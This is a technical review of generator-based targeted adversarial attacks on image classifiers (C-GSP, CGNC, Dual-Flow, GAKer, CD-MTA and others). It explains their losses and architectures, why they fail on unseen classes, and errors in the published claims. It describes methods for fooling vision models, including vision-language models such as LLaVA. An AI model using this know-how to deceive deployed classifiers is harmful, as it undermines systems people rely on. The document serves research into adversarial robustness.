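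The code comes from Stable Diffusion 2, a diffusion model that produces pictures from text by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The model does this on a compressed version of the picture, a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each. 2D-TGAF feeds the class name into the model and keeps the resulting grid without turning it into a visible picture. It then resizes the grid to match the image features and merges the two with a convolution and several attention layers. The tanh step and the cross-entropy loss are the same as in C-GSP.

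During training, 2D-TGAF also divides each perturbation into nine blocks of irregular size and blanks out two at random before the surrogate scores the image, so the rest of the perturbation has to be enough to produce the target class. In the paper's tests on six other models, 2D-TGAF averaged 68.9% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, compared with 52.8% for CGNC. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the averages were 64.3% and 58.4%, respectively.

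### Dual-Flow: a generator that can already draw

Dual-Flow returns to CGNC's text input but changes the generator. Chen and colleagues fine-tune Stable Diffusion, which can already generate a wide range of objects, rather than train a new network.

The attack first uses the unmodified diffusion model to move the source image a quarter of the way towards noise in six small steps, without any target. A fine-tuned copy of the model then moves the image back in six steps, while cross-attention layers supply the CLIP embedding of the target's name. The fine-tuning uses LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

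At each step back, the model outputs a velocity v, the direction and speed at which the image should change. The training program uses it to estimate the finished image straight away:

x̂ = x_t − t · v(x_t, t, c)

Here x_t is the partly noisy image and t is its distance from the clean end of the path. The program clips x̂ to the perturbation budget, scores it with the surrogate, and updates the added matrices. Each step therefore contributes to the attack, and the model trains on the same kind of partly noisy images that it will process in use.

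A pretrained diffusion model is not enough for good transfer without this match. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, versions that added random noise instead of following the fixed path averaged between 14.9% and 46.0% on other models, compared with 70.8% for the standard version.

Before trimming, the output keeps the layout and colours of the source image but looks like the target class. Trimming removes most of the visible change. Dual-Flow trims with a hard cut-off instead of C-GSP's smooth tanh step and still transfers better, so the tanh step can't be essential in general.

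### Does transfer depend on complete target features?

Liu, Peng and colleagues also argue, more generally, that whether a perturbation transfers depends on how complete its target-class features are and how much of the image they occupy. A barometer without a pointer, for instance, might fool one network but not another that relies on the pointer. In the version of their paper published at the AAAI conference in 2026, they present both factors as validated.

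The direct evidence is a few example images. In one, covering the buttons on a photograph of a trench coat changed the classifier's answer to "lab coat". In another, adding more and more sea lion features to a picture raised the probability of "sea lion". Two more examples show perturbations from C-GSP and CGNC. Those for "barometer" lack the pointer and scale markings, and those for "fig" are concentrated near the edges of the image. The trench coat example uses an ordinary photograph rather than a perturbation, and the paper gives no measure of the completeness or amount of features over a larger sample.

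Their tests of the method's parts cover many more images but are less direct. Replacing the two-dimensional code with CLIP's text embedding lowered the average on other models from 68.9% to 62.7% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and from 64.3% to 59.9% with ResNet-152. But the two codes come from different models and differ greatly in length, so the drop may not be due to the spatial layout. Removing the mask lowered the average by 4.3 points with ResNet-152. This fits the claim about amount, but a mask also makes the perturbation more redundant, which could help even if the total amount of target features stayed the same.

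Chen and colleagues ran a better test. They gave classifiers stretched perturbations without the source images, much as Yang and colleagues had done. If a classifier recognises the target in the perturbation alone, the target features must be fairly complete. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, six other models recognised the target in an average of 30.4% of CGNC's perturbations and 73.1% of Dual-Flow's. Dual-Flow also transfers better overall, as expected if the claim is true.

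The results for individual models fit less well with the claim that more complete features help an attack transfer. DenseNet-121 recognised the target in 39.1% of CGNC's perturbations and 80.4% of Dual-Flow's, yet both attacks succeeded against it 85.7% of the time. When the surrogate was Inception-v3, VGG-16 recognised the target in only 3.4% of CGNC's perturbations when shown them alone, but CGNC's altered images still fooled it 52.5% of the time. More complete features probably help, but an attack can clearly transfer without them. None of these experiments tests the claim directly by removing features from a perturbation and measuring its transfer again.

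### Why more targets weaken a generator

Each of these generators uses one set of weights to produce the patterns for every target. Yang and colleagues found that C-GSP performs well with a moderate number of targets but gets worse as more are added, which they attribute to the limited capacity of a single network.

Fang and colleagues measured how much a generator's success rate suffers when it is shared among only eight targets. They took a finished CGNC generator and trained it for five more epochs (passes through the training images) on one target at a time. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the average success rate on other models rose from 52.8% to 60.5%. Blanking out random patches of the perturbation during this extra training raised it further, to 70.0%. The gain varied by target, and without the blanking, two of the eight targets did worse than before.

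A longer list also leaves less training for each target, so limited capacity may not be the only cause. CGNC trains for ten epochs on about 1.28 million images, which gives each of eight targets about 1.6 million training examples. With 200 targets and the same schedule, each gets about 64,000. The amount of training data has a large effect on its own, since CGNC's average fell from 58.4% to 37.9% with a quarter of the images. To separate the two causes, an experiment would have to lengthen training in proportion to the number of targets.

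The decline also depends on the generator's design. With 200 targets and ResNet-152 as the surrogate, CGNC was 14.7 points ahead of C-GSP. Fang and colleagues report that five CGNC generators with 200 targets each perform about as well as twenty C-GSP generators with 50 each. Sun and colleagues compared C-GSP with ESMA, another generator steered by labels, using 200 targets. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ESMA averaged 56.5% on seven other models, compared with 35.6% for C-GSP. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, ESMA averaged 24.5%, below C-GSP's 29.8%.

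### Why C-GSP groups dissimilar classes

To cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Yang and colleagues train 20 generators with 50 targets each. They give each generator dissimilar classes because, in their experiments, a generator with similar targets learned less well and transferred worse. They show both this result and the decline with longer target lists as curves, without giving the numbers.

The surrogate's last layer suggests a reason. It computes the logit of class a as d_a · h, where h is the list of final features and d_a is the list of weights for that class (leaving out a constant). The lead of class a over class b is then

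z_a − z_b = (d_a − d_b) · h

For two similar dog breeds, the weights d_a and d_b are nearly the same, so most image changes that raise one logit also raise the other. To make the classifier predict one breed, the generator has to find the few features that separate them. If both breeds are among its target classes, training steps for the two push those features in opposite directions. Dissimilar targets should interfere less.

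C-GSP uses these weight lists to form its groups. It computes a similarity between every pair of classes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then draws a group with a probability proportional to the determinant of the group's similarity matrix. For two classes with similarity s, the determinant is

1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s²

A pair with a similarity of 0.9 gets a value of 0.19, and a pair with a similarity of 0.1 gets 0.99, so the second pair is about five times as likely. The procedure repeats with the remaining classes until every class has a group. The last group consists of the 50 classes that are left, however similar they are.

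With this division, C-GSP averaged 29.1% on six other models when the targets came from all 1,000 classes and the surrogate was Inception-v3. The per-image Logit attack averaged 2.0% on the same task. C-GSP's result is well below its 51.1% for eight targets, but the two tests used different targets, so the drop doesn't measure only the effect of having more targets.

Sun and colleagues measured the effect of the choice of training classes, although on GAKer, their own generator, which takes a picture of the target as input. In transfer from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, the success rate on the training classes was 16.5 points higher with 200 dissimilar classes than with 200 random ones. Some of this difference may come from the targets themselves, since a class that resembles few of the classifier's other classes may be easier to hit whichever classes the generator is trained on. Isolating the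 effect of grouping would require keeping a target fixed and changing only the classes trained alongside it.

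## Why training on known classes does not carry over

Sun and colleagues trained C-GSP on 200 ImageNet classes with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Its targeted success rate on ResNet-50 was 87.06% for those 200 classes and 0.05% for the 800 unseen ones. CGNC, which takes the target class's name as input instead of its position on a list, does slightly better. When Gonçalves and colleagues retrained it on the same 200 classes, it reached 2.45% on the unseen ones. Two other networks gave similar results. The table shows targeted success rates in per cent, with each network as both surrogate and victim.

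| Network | C-GSP, known classes | C-GSP, unseen classes | CGNC, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.06 | 0.05 | 2.45 |
| VGG-19 | 90.15 | 0.08 | 3.70 |
| DenseNet-121 | 90.11 | 0.05 | 2.80 |

The drop occurs because the generator fails to produce the right perturbation for an unknown class. Poor transfer between models can't explain it, because the surrogate and the victim are the same model. Suitable perturbations almost certainly exist, too. When Sun and colleagues aimed the per-image attack MIM at the 200 known classes, it reached its target on ResNet-50 99.35% of the time, and for a per-image attack those classes are no different from the other 800. *MAAG* (2025), a later multi-target attack, also notes that most existing attacks generalise poorly to unknown classes.

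### A label that training never touches

For C-GSP, the cause lies in the first layer of the mapping network, which reads the one-hot label. This layer multiplies the label e_c by a matrix of weights A and adds a constant vector b:

h = A e_c + b

The only 1 in e_c is in position c, so A e_c is column c of A. Each class has its own column, and the label determines which one is used.

Now let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to h in a training step with target c. By the chain rule,

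∂L/∂A = g e_cᵀ

This is a matrix with g in column c and zeros in all the others, so the step changes only the column for class c.

In this example, a classifier has four classes, and a generator trains on only two of them, cat and dog. The matrix has two rows and starts with random numbers. The first step uses the target "cat" and g = (2, −1), and the second uses "dog" and g = (−1, 3). The step size is 0.1.

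| | Cat | Dog | Fish | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0.3, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0.5) | (0.2, −0.3) | (−0.4, 0.2) |
| After the "cat" step | (0.1, 0.2) | (−0.1, 0.5) | (0.2, −0.3) | (−0.4, 0.2) |
| After the "dog" step | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.0, 0.2) | (0.2, −0.3) | (−0.4, 0.2) |

The columns for fish and bird keep their random starting values however long training lasts, except that some optimisers shrink all weights towards zero, which adds no information about either class. The later layers will turn (0.2, −0.3) into some pattern, but nothing connects that pattern with fish. If the random numbers for fish and bird had been swapped at the start, the generator would now produce the same pattern for "bird" that it produces for "fish".

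This symmetry puts a ceiling on the success rate. For a given source image, let q_k be the probability that the victim reports class k when the generator receives the label of an unseen class. The probability is taken over all possible random starting values, so it is the same for every unseen label. The expected success rate, averaged over the 800 unseen classes, is then

(q₁ + … + q₈₀₀) / 800 ≤ 1/800 = 0.125%

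The sum can't exceed 1 because the victim assigns only one class to each image. C-GSP scored between 0.00% and 0.15% on unseen classes across all the surrogates and ordinary victim models that Sun and colleagues tried. The highest value is slightly above the ceiling, but the ceiling applies to the average over many training runs, and a single run can exceed it by chance.

A larger generator or longer training would not help, nor would a different loss, since the derivation holds for any loss. In attacks on face recognition, Yang and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a distance between features but still used a label to choose the person, so their generator would have the same problem with people absent from its training. The surrogate's scores for unseen classes do affect training, because cross-entropy with the target "cat" also lowers the probability of "fish". But no training step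 connects the label "fish" with raising that probability.

C-GSP's design makes it fail on unseen classes, so beating it there shows little. Sun and colleagues report that GAKer, their generator steered by a target image, has a success rate about 14.13 percentage points higher than other generators on unseen classes. That figure is its average lead over C-GSP, the only rival they tested on those classes. GAKer's own average is 14.19%, so it would have had about the same lead over any attack that ignored the target. The result is good evidence that the target image affects GAKer's output, but not that GAKer is better than other ways of steering a generator.

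C-GSP is more useful as a placebo. Sun and colleagues also showed altered images to Qwen-VL and LLaVA, two models that answer questions about pictures, and asked whether the target class was present. For unseen classes, the models answered yes for 8.15% and 7.02% of the unaltered images, but for 12.50% and 13.85% of those altered by C-GSP with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Since C-GSP has no information about these targets, the increase probably comes from the disturbance itself, which may make the models more likely to answer yes. The C-GSP rates are a fairer baseline for this test than the rates for clean images.

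### Two hundred points in a space of 512 dimensions

CGNC doesn't have this defect because it uses one set of weights to process the CLIP text codes of all classes. Training on "cat" therefore also changes the response to "fish", as the same derivation shows.

Each training step again changes the weights by a multiple of g e_iᵀ, where e_i is now the text code of a known class. With plain gradient descent, the total change over the whole of training is

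ΔA = Σ G_i e_iᵀ

The sum runs over the 200 known classes, and G_i collects all the corrections from steps with target i. For a new code e, the learned part of the response is

ΔA e = Σ (e_i · e) G_i

This is a sum of the corrections for known classes, each weighted by the similarity between its code and the new one. It has no term for the unseen class itself. With one-hot labels, every product e_i · e is zero for an unseen class, so the sum is zero, as in C-GSP.

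Suppose the only known classes are "cat" and "dog", and the code for the unseen class "lynx" has a similarity of 0.8 with "cat" and 0.6 with "dog". The learned response to "lynx" is then 0.8 G_cat + 0.6 G_dog. This may well produce something cat-like, but the part of the code that distinguishes a lynx from cats and dogs passes only through weights that still have their random starting values. Even with 200 known classes, the codes span at most 200 of the 512 dimensions, which leaves at least 312 untrained.

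In CGNC, this calculation applies most directly to the cross-attention layers, where one weight matrix multiplies the text code with no step in between. It is exact only for plain gradient descent, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale the change to each weight separately. The later layers are also nonlinear. Even so, training fixes the relation between code and perturbation for only 200 codes, and the result for any other code depends on how the network happens to generalise. The condensed code of 16 numbers has a similar problem, because training favours keeping the differences among the known classes in it, but not the differences between, say, two unseen kinds of fish.

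Some information does carry over, since CGNC's 2.45% success rate is about 24 times the rate for random answers among 1,000 classes. With the same surrogate, its success rate on other models ranged from 2.09% on DenseNet-121 to 0.23% on DeiT, a vision transformer. If blending explains these successes, they should occur mostly in unseen classes that closely resemble a known one. Gonçalves and colleagues give only averages, so this remains unchecked.

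It is also unclear how well Gonçalves and colleagues trained this version of CGNC. They state that every method saw 65,000 pairs of images and targets per epoch. Over CGNC's ten epochs, that makes 3,250 examples per target, about a twentieth of what each would get with 200 targets under the original schedule of Fang and colleagues. But the reported training times suggest that CGNC saw the full ImageNet training set in each epoch. An epoch took 27.68 hours for CGNC and 1.45 hours for CD-MTA, the generator that Gonçalves and colleagues propose. That is about 19 times as long, and the full training set is larger than 65,000 images by a similar factor. The paper doesn't report the retrained generator's success rate on its known classes, which would show whether it had learned its task.

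Results for GAKer support the idea that the number of codes matters. Sun and colleagues varied the number of target images per known class from 1 to 1,300 and found lower success rates with fewer than the standard 325. GAKer has 200 codes to learn from with one image per class, as many as CGNC, and 65,000 with 325. Training on more known classes also helps, but even with 500, GAKer's success rate was only 49.45% on 500 unseen classes, with ResNet-50 as both surrogate and victim. These experiments don't show that CGNC would improve with more descriptions per class, since GAKer's codes contain different information.

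### Why a class loss permits memorising

The loss may matter as well as the input. Cross-entropy depends on the target only through its class. One generator could compute a suitable pattern from the content of the text code, while another could identify which of the 200 codes it has received and output a stored pattern. If their patterns for the known classes are equally good, their losses are identical throughout training, so the loss does not favour the generator that would also work for a new class.

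Memorising has a cost when the loss compares the altered image with one particular photograph of the target. Suppose the loss is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's features for the two images, and scale the features of each photograph to length 1. A generator that stores a single pattern per class can at best match the average direction of that class. If m is the average of the scaled features, its average loss can't fall below

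1 − ‖m‖

For two photographs with features 60 degrees apart, ‖m‖ is the cosine of 30 degrees, or about 0.87. Memorising then leaves a loss of 0.13, which the generator can reduce only by using information from the individual photograph. If the features are only 10 degrees apart, the remaining loss is 0.004, so the generator gains almost nothing by using that information.

A classifier's last layers tend to place photographs of the same class close together, so one memorised pattern per class can match most of them well. Its middle layers keep more information about pose, position and background, so a single pattern matches them poorly. If memorising is the problem, success on unseen classes should rise as the loss moves from the class scores to earlier layers, at least until the features are too simple to identify the object.

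### Do failed attacks land in known classes?

If a generator has memorised its known classes, an image meant to be classified as "fish", an unseen class, might be classified as "dog", a known one. To look for this effect, Gonçalves and colleagues made 40,000 altered images with each of CGNC, GAKer and CD-MTA, targeting only unseen classes, and passed them to black-box classifiers. They then calculated what share of the misclassified images had been assigned to the 200 known classes.

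The share was about 30% for CGNC and GAKer and about 20% for images with random noise. CD-MTA's share was close to that of random noise. Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that CGNC and GAKer overfit to the known classes and ignore the unfamiliar input.

The 20% for noise is simply the known classes' share of all classes. An image from an unseen class has 999 possible wrong answers, of which 200 are known classes. The effect is therefore the ten points above that level. Suppose memorised patterns pull a share d of the misclassified images into known classes, while the rest scatter as they do with noise. Then

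d + 0.2 × (1 − d) = 0.3, which gives d = 0.125

On this estimate, memorised patterns account for one misclassified image in eight. Even if all of those images had reached their targets, CGNC's success rate on unseen classes would have risen only from about 2% to less than 15%, while C-GSP reaches 87% on its known classes. Most of CGNC's failed images were classified as other unseen classes, which a pull towards known classes doesn't explain.

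The comparison between attacks is also evidence against drift as the main cause. CGNC and GAKer had about the same share of images in known classes, but GAKer's success rate on unseen classes was 41.69% on ResNet-50, 17 times CGNC's.

CD-MTA's result depends on what counts as misclassified. Random noise has no target, so the definition that fits all four cases is any wrong answer for the source image. That definition includes successful attacks, which always land in an unseen class, so an attack that succeeds often would have a low share in known classes even if its failures drifted strongly toward them. For example, CD-MTA succeeded 56.90% of the time from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152. If nearly all its images were misclassified and 20% of them landed in known classes, those would make up about 46% of its failures (20/43.1). The paper could mean this definition or one that excludes successes,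 so CD-MTA's similarity to noise is weak evidence that it doesn't drift.

On the other hand, a small drift doesn't rule out memorising. Given an unfamiliar code, a generator with 200 stored patterns may produce a mixture of several, as in the calculation for CGNC, and a classifier could assign such a mixture to almost any class. Or the perturbation may be too weak to change the classifier's answer, so the image drops out of the count. A share of 60% or 80% would have been strong evidence of memorising, but 30% is compatible with either memorising or some other cause of failure.

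### Moving the loss to another layer

In another experiment, Gonçalves and colleagues tested the role of the loss more directly. They trained CD-MTA several times with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, each time comparing the altered image and the target image at a different layer. The input was always a target image. They measured the average success rate on the 800 unseen classes with other networks as victims.

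Losses on feature maps of 14 by 14 positions worked best, and the choice among layers of that size made little difference. Losses on earlier layers, on the deepest feature maps (7 by 7 positions) and on the logits did worse. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that the early layers don't yet contain enough information to tell objects apart, while the deepest ones are too closely tied to the classes and images of the surrogate's training set.

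This is the order we would expect from memorising. The input stayed the same, so the loss clearly matters, but it is less clear whether memorising is the reason. The logits are 1,000 numbers without positions, whereas a 14 by 14 feature map in ResNet-50 holds about 200,000 numbers, so the feature map gives the generator much more detailed feedback. Deep features may also be more specific to ResNet-50, which would reduce success on other networks for both known and unseen classes.

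The success rate on known classes would help to separate these explanations, but the published graph covers only the unseen classes. If memorising is the cause, the gap between known and unseen classes should widen as the loss moves towards the logits. If the deep features just transfer badly between models, both rates should fall together.

The version of CD-MTA with a loss on logits is also not equivalent to CGNC. Its loss compares all the logits of the altered image with those of the target image, which can differ between photographs of the same class. Cross-entropy with a class label ignores those differences and might do worse.

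Gonçalves and colleagues repeated the experiment with victims trained on other datasets, whose classes the surrogate had not learned either. For birds, cars and aircraft, the 14 by 14 layers again worked best. For CIFAR-10 and three other datasets with broader classes, the 14 by 14 layers had no clear advantage over layers with 28 by 28 positions.

### Separating the steering signal from the loss

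CGNC differs from GAKer and CD-MTA in both respects at once: it takes a name and trains with a class loss, while they take an image and train with a loss on features. Fang and colleagues compared text codes with one-hot labels under the same loss, but only for eight known classes. The layer experiment varied the loss but not the input. A controlled experiment would combine each kind of input with each kind of loss:

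| Input | Class loss | Feature loss |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | as in CGNC | missing |
| Target image | missing | as in GAKer and CD-MTA |

All four versions would need the same generator design, 200 known classes and number of training steps, and the experimenter would measure each version's success on known and unseen classes. If a generator steered by images still worked on unseen classes after training with cross-entropy, the input would be the main cause of CGNC's failure. If its success dropped to CGNC's level, the main cause would be the loss. It is also possible that success on unseen classes requires both image input and feature loss.

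For a fair comparison, the feature loss in both rows should compare the altered image with the average features of the target class, because a generator that receives only a name has no information about which photograph the loss will use. Both versions should also have the same number of codes per class. The experimenter could write 325 descriptions for each class, or give the image version only one photograph per class. The diffusion model that Liu, Peng and colleagues use for 2D-TGAF could also supply the extra codes, since different starting noise gives different codes for the same name.

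The experiment also needs to control for the source of the image features. GAKer takes them from the surrogate, which has already learned the 800 unseen classes, and Gonçalves and colleagues suspect that this is largely why GAKer works on them. To test this, the experimenter could train the image version twice, once with features from the surrogate and once with features from a network that has learned only the 200 known classes.

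## Steering by the features of a target image

An attacker who wants a classifier to label an altered panda image "fish" can supply a photograph of a fish instead of the class name. A network computes features for any picture, even one of an object outside its list of classes, so the attack can try to give the altered image the same features as the photograph. GAKer, the generator that Sun and colleagues presented in 2024, works this way, but the idea comes from older per-image attacks.

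### Matching one picture at a time

Sabour, Cao and colleagues described such an attack in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016). It looks for an altered image x′ that solves

minimise ‖φ(x′) − φ(x_t)‖², subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here φ gives the features in a chosen layer, x is the source image and x_t is the target image, which they call the guide. They usually set the budget ε to 10.

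The formula contains no class, but an image altered to match the target's features usually gets the target's class too. For 100 random pairs of images, Sabour and colleagues matched features in the last layer before the logits of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. CaffeNet assigned 95% of the altered images to the target image's class and none to the source image's class. With a budget of 10, the attack closed 88% of the distance between the two images' features in that layer, but only 34% in the second convolutional layer. Deep features are therefore much easier to imitate than early ones.

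The figures for the deep layer were nearly the same in a copy of CaffeNet with random orthogonal weights. Small pixel changes can apparently move deep features a long way even in an untrained network. In training, the network learns which features go with which class, and a feature-matching attack relies on that association without using a label itself.

On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images, but usually not as the class of the target image. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) redesigned the attack to transfer better in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They kept the distance between features as the loss but minimised it with MIM's momentum steps, and tested which layer gave the best transfer. Their targeted success rate was 32.6 percentage points higher than that of MIM with an ordinary class loss on CIFAR-10, with DenseNet-121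 as the surrogate, ResNet-50 as the victim and a budget of about 18. The best layer depended on the surrogate but hardly on the victim, which matters because an attacker can't test layers on a victim they can't access.

However, a single target image can be unrepresentative of its class. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, a 2020 follow-up, replaces the image with a learned distribution of the class's features in each layer. Attacks transferred best when they used layers whose features separate the classes well without following the surrogate's output too closely. The drawback is that the attacker needs enough images of each class to learn its distribution.

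*Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) points out that comparing feature grids position by position causes another problem, because an object that moves in the picture also moves in the grid. Suppose a feature responds to fish, and its values along a strip of four positions are (5, 0, 0, 0) for a fish on the left and (0, 0, 0, 5) for the same fish on the right. The Euclidean distance between the two strips is about 7.1, but the distance from either one to an empty strip is 5, so by this measure a picture with no fish is the better match. Averaging over the positions removes the problem, since both fish strips average 1.25, but it also discards the layout.

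The attacks by Sabour et al. and Inkawhich et al. need no training beyond the surrogate's own, so they can target any class for which the attacker has an image. The 2020 attack must first learn the feature distribution of each class. GAKer is new in that it trains one network to match features, so a single pass through the network replaces the optimisation for each pair of images.

### Two meanings of "latent space"

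The full title of GAKer's paper refers to "latent infection", and many other papers describe attacks in "latent space". The word "latent" has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

In feature matching, the latent space consists of a classifier's features, and the attacker's goal is defined in that space. A classifier turns pixels into features but cannot turn features back into pixels, so the attacker searches by changing the pixels and checking how the features change.

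The other latent space belongs to a model that produces images. Stable Diffusion, for example, includes an encoder that compresses a picture into a smaller code and a decoder that turns the code back into a picture. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) encodes the source image, changes the code over 150 steps, and decodes it after each step so that a surrogate classifier can score the result. The attack searches in the latent space, but its objective is an ordinary class loss. The decoder tends to turn small changes in the code into smooth, broad changes in the picture, and Shaar and colleagues credit this for the attack's good transfer to vision transformers.

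The attack is untargeted. Its success rate averaged 89.9% over nine networks, including the surrogate, ResNet-50, but any wrong answer counted as a success, so the result is not evidence about whether an attack can reach an unseen class. The pixel budget of 16 is also a soft limit, because the loss penalises larger changes without forbidding them.

*Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space* (Shukla and Banerjee, 2023) uses the phrase "latent (feature) space", which treats "latent" and "feature" as synonyms. Its generator compresses and rebuilds an image, and it trains alongside the classifier it has to fool. The targeted version uses cross-entropy with a fixed target class. Despite the word "feature", it doesn't match the features of any target image, and the attacker would have to retrain it for a new class.

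### How GAKer works

GAKer has two parts, a feature extractor and a generator. The feature extractor is the surrogate classifier without its last layer, and its weights stay frozen. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it turns the target image into a list of 2,048 numbers with no spatial layout. The attacker still needs the extractor after training because every new target image has to pass through it.

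The generator is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image to a coarse grid in several stages and then enlarges it again, with direct links between stages of equal size. Its input is the source image, and each of its blocks computes new features from those of the previous block.

The target's features reach the generator in two steps. They first pass through what Sun and colleagues call the feature transform module, two linear layers with a GELU between them. (A GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones close to zero.) They then pass through a dimension-matching module, a linear layer followed by a GELU, which converts them to the length a block needs. Each block has its own dimension-matching module because the blocks have features of different sizes. The block then adds the result to its own features. This addition is the "infection",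 which mixes the surrogate's features of the fish into the generator's features of the panda at every stage.

The output is a complete image, which GAKer trims to the perturbation budget:

x′ = min(x + ε, max(G(x, x_t), x − ε))

If a source pixel has a value of 100 and the budget is 16, the result must lie between 84 and 116, so an output of 130 becomes 116 and an output of 90 stays at 90. This is a hard cut-off, unlike the tanh step in C-GSP.

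### The loss in numbers

GAKer compares features by cosine distance, which depends on their direction but not on their length:

D(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

With F for the feature extractor and δ = x′ − x for the perturbation after trimming, the loss for one pair of images is

L = D(F(x′), F(x_t)) + α · D(F(δ), F(x_t))

The first term pulls the features of the altered image towards those of the target image. The second does the same for the features of the perturbation alone, treated as an image. Sun and colleagues give the second term half the weight of the first (α = 0.5).

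The following example uses invented features with three numbers each.

| Input to the extractor | Features | Cosine with target | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target image (fish) | (2, 1, 2) | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Source image (panda) | (0, 4, 0) | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Altered image | (1, 2, 2) | 0.889 | 0.111 |
| Perturbation alone | (0, 3, 4) | 0.733 | 0.267 |

For the altered image, the product with the target is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8. Both lists have length 3, so the cosine is 8/9. The loss is

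0.111 + 0.5 × 0.267 = 0.244

Doubling the altered image's features to (2, 4, 4) would keep their proportions the same and leave the loss unchanged, but the Euclidean distance that Sabour and colleagues minimise would grow from 1.4 to 3.6.

The second term encourages the generator to put features of the target into the perturbation itself, rather than produce a pattern that works only together with the source image. To test the term, Sun and colleagues trained the generator with α set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and found that 0.5 worked best. They show the results only as a graph, so it is hard to judge how large the gain is over α = 0, which removes the term.

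### Why the loss needs no class label

The surrogate's missing last layer explains how matching features can change the reported class. As described earlier, that layer computes the logit of class k as d_k · h, from the class's weights d_k and the final features h. If the generator matches the target's direction perfectly, the altered image's features are c · F(x_t) for some positive number c. Then

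z_k = d_k · (c F(x_t)) = c (d_k · F(x_t))

Each logit is c times its value for the target image, so the logits keep the same order and the surrogate assigns both images to the same class. This holds for any class, whether or not the generator has trained on it, and the calculation never uses the class's name or its position in the list of classes.

A good but imperfect match offers no such guarantee. In the example, let "fish" have the weights (1, 0, 1) and "panda" the weights (0, 2, 0). The target image then scores 4 for "fish" and 2 for "panda". The altered image, with features (1, 2, 2), scores 3 for "fish" and 4 for "panda", so the attack fails even though the cosine is 0.889. Another altered image, with features (2, 0, 1), has almost the same cosine, 0.894, but scores 3 for "fish" and 0 for "panda", so the attack succeeds.

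Cross-entropy with the label "fish" would give a loss of 1.31 for the failure and 0.05 for the success, whereas the first term of GAKer's loss is about 0.11 for both. GAKer can train without naming a class, but it loses information about where the class boundaries are.

Labels still influence the choice of known classes and training photographs. The surrogate was also trained on labelled pictures of the 800 unseen classes, and Gonçalves and colleagues object that this leaks information about those classes.

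Some generators take a picture of the target as input but keep the class scores (logits) in the loss. *AIM* (Li, Ma and Jiang, 2025) resizes the target image and uses small convolutions to turn it into a scale and a shift for each position of the generator's features. Its targeted loss pulls the altered image's middle-layer features towards the target image's and away from the source's, and pulls all the logits towards the target image's logits. This loss contains no label either, but it ties the generator to the surrogate's list of classes. The difference from GAKer is smaller than it looks, because only one linear layer separates GAKer's features from the logits.

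### Results on known and unseen classes

Sun and colleagues measured these targeted success rates, in per cent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The last column gives the unseen-class rate as a percentage of the known-class rate.

| Victim model | Known classes | Unseen classes | Unseen relative to known |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (white-box) | 96.61 | 41.69 | 43 |
| ResNet-152 | 83.36 | 23.05 | 28 |
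| VGG-19 | 82.20 | 26.02 | 32 |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.95 | 23.80 | 29 |
| Inception-v3 | 34.27 | 5.85 | 17 |
| ViT | 20.84 | 1.44 | 7 |
| DeiT | 50.31 | 4.99 | 10 |
| CLIP | 20.13 | 4.36 | 22 |

The target image steers the generator towards classes it has never trained on. On ResNet-50, GAKer's attacks succeed for unseen target classes about 40% of the time, while C-GSP's almost never do. On ViT, a vision transformer, GAKer's success rate is only 1.44%, but that is still 14 times the rate expected from random answers.

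But changing the model weakens the attack more when the class is unseen. If the two difficulties were independent, the last column would stay near 43, but it falls to about 30 on the more similar convolutional networks and to 7 on ViT. Perhaps ResNet-50 only narrowly classifies the altered images as an unseen class, so a small difference in another model's scores is enough to undo the attack. Checking this would require knowing how far the target's logit exceeds the others, which Sun and colleagues don't report.

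The gap between known and unseen classes also reflects a difference in the target images. For a known class, Sun and colleagues use the training photograph with the lowest classification loss, which was already a target during the generator's training. For an unseen class, they choose at random from ten fairly clear photographs among the class's 50 validation images. A generator might do worse with any unfamiliar or less typical picture, even one of a known class. Testing with new photographs of the known classes would show how much of the gap is due to the class itself. The attacker's choice of picture may also matter, since the ten photographs are a favourable selection.

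Sun and colleagues ran the same tests with two other surrogates. The next table gives averages, in per cent, over the seven victims other than the surrogate, so it leaves out the white-box results.

| Generator and targets | From ResNet-50 | From VGG-19 | From DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP, known classes | 35.6 | 15.4 | 29.8 |
| ESMA, known classes | 56.5 | 16.3 | 24.5 |
| GAKer, known classes | 53.3 | 16.0 | 44.9 |
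| GAKer, unseen classes | 12.8 | 5.5 | 12.5 |

On known classes, GAKer's success rate is similar to that of the generators steered by labels, and much higher when DenseNet-121 is the surrogate. Using an image instead of a label therefore does little harm on these classes. Sun and colleagues also compared GAKer with ten separate TTP generators, each trained for one class. On those ten classes, GAKer's average success rate over all eight victims was higher with ResNet-50 as the surrogate (65.4% against 58.5%) but lower with DenseNet-121 (59.5% against 64.9%) and VGG-19 (25.5% against 37.0%).

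The GAKer paper misstates two results. The text reports a 41.69% success rate on unseen classes with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG-19 as the victim, but the paper's table gives 26.02% for that pair and 41.69% for ResNet-50 as both surrogate and victim. The text therefore presents a white-box result as a black-box one. The abstract gives GAKer's lead on unseen classes as 14.13%, but it should be 14.13 percentage points. That lead comes from averages that include the white-box tests. Without them, GAKer's average over the three surrogates is about 10.3%.

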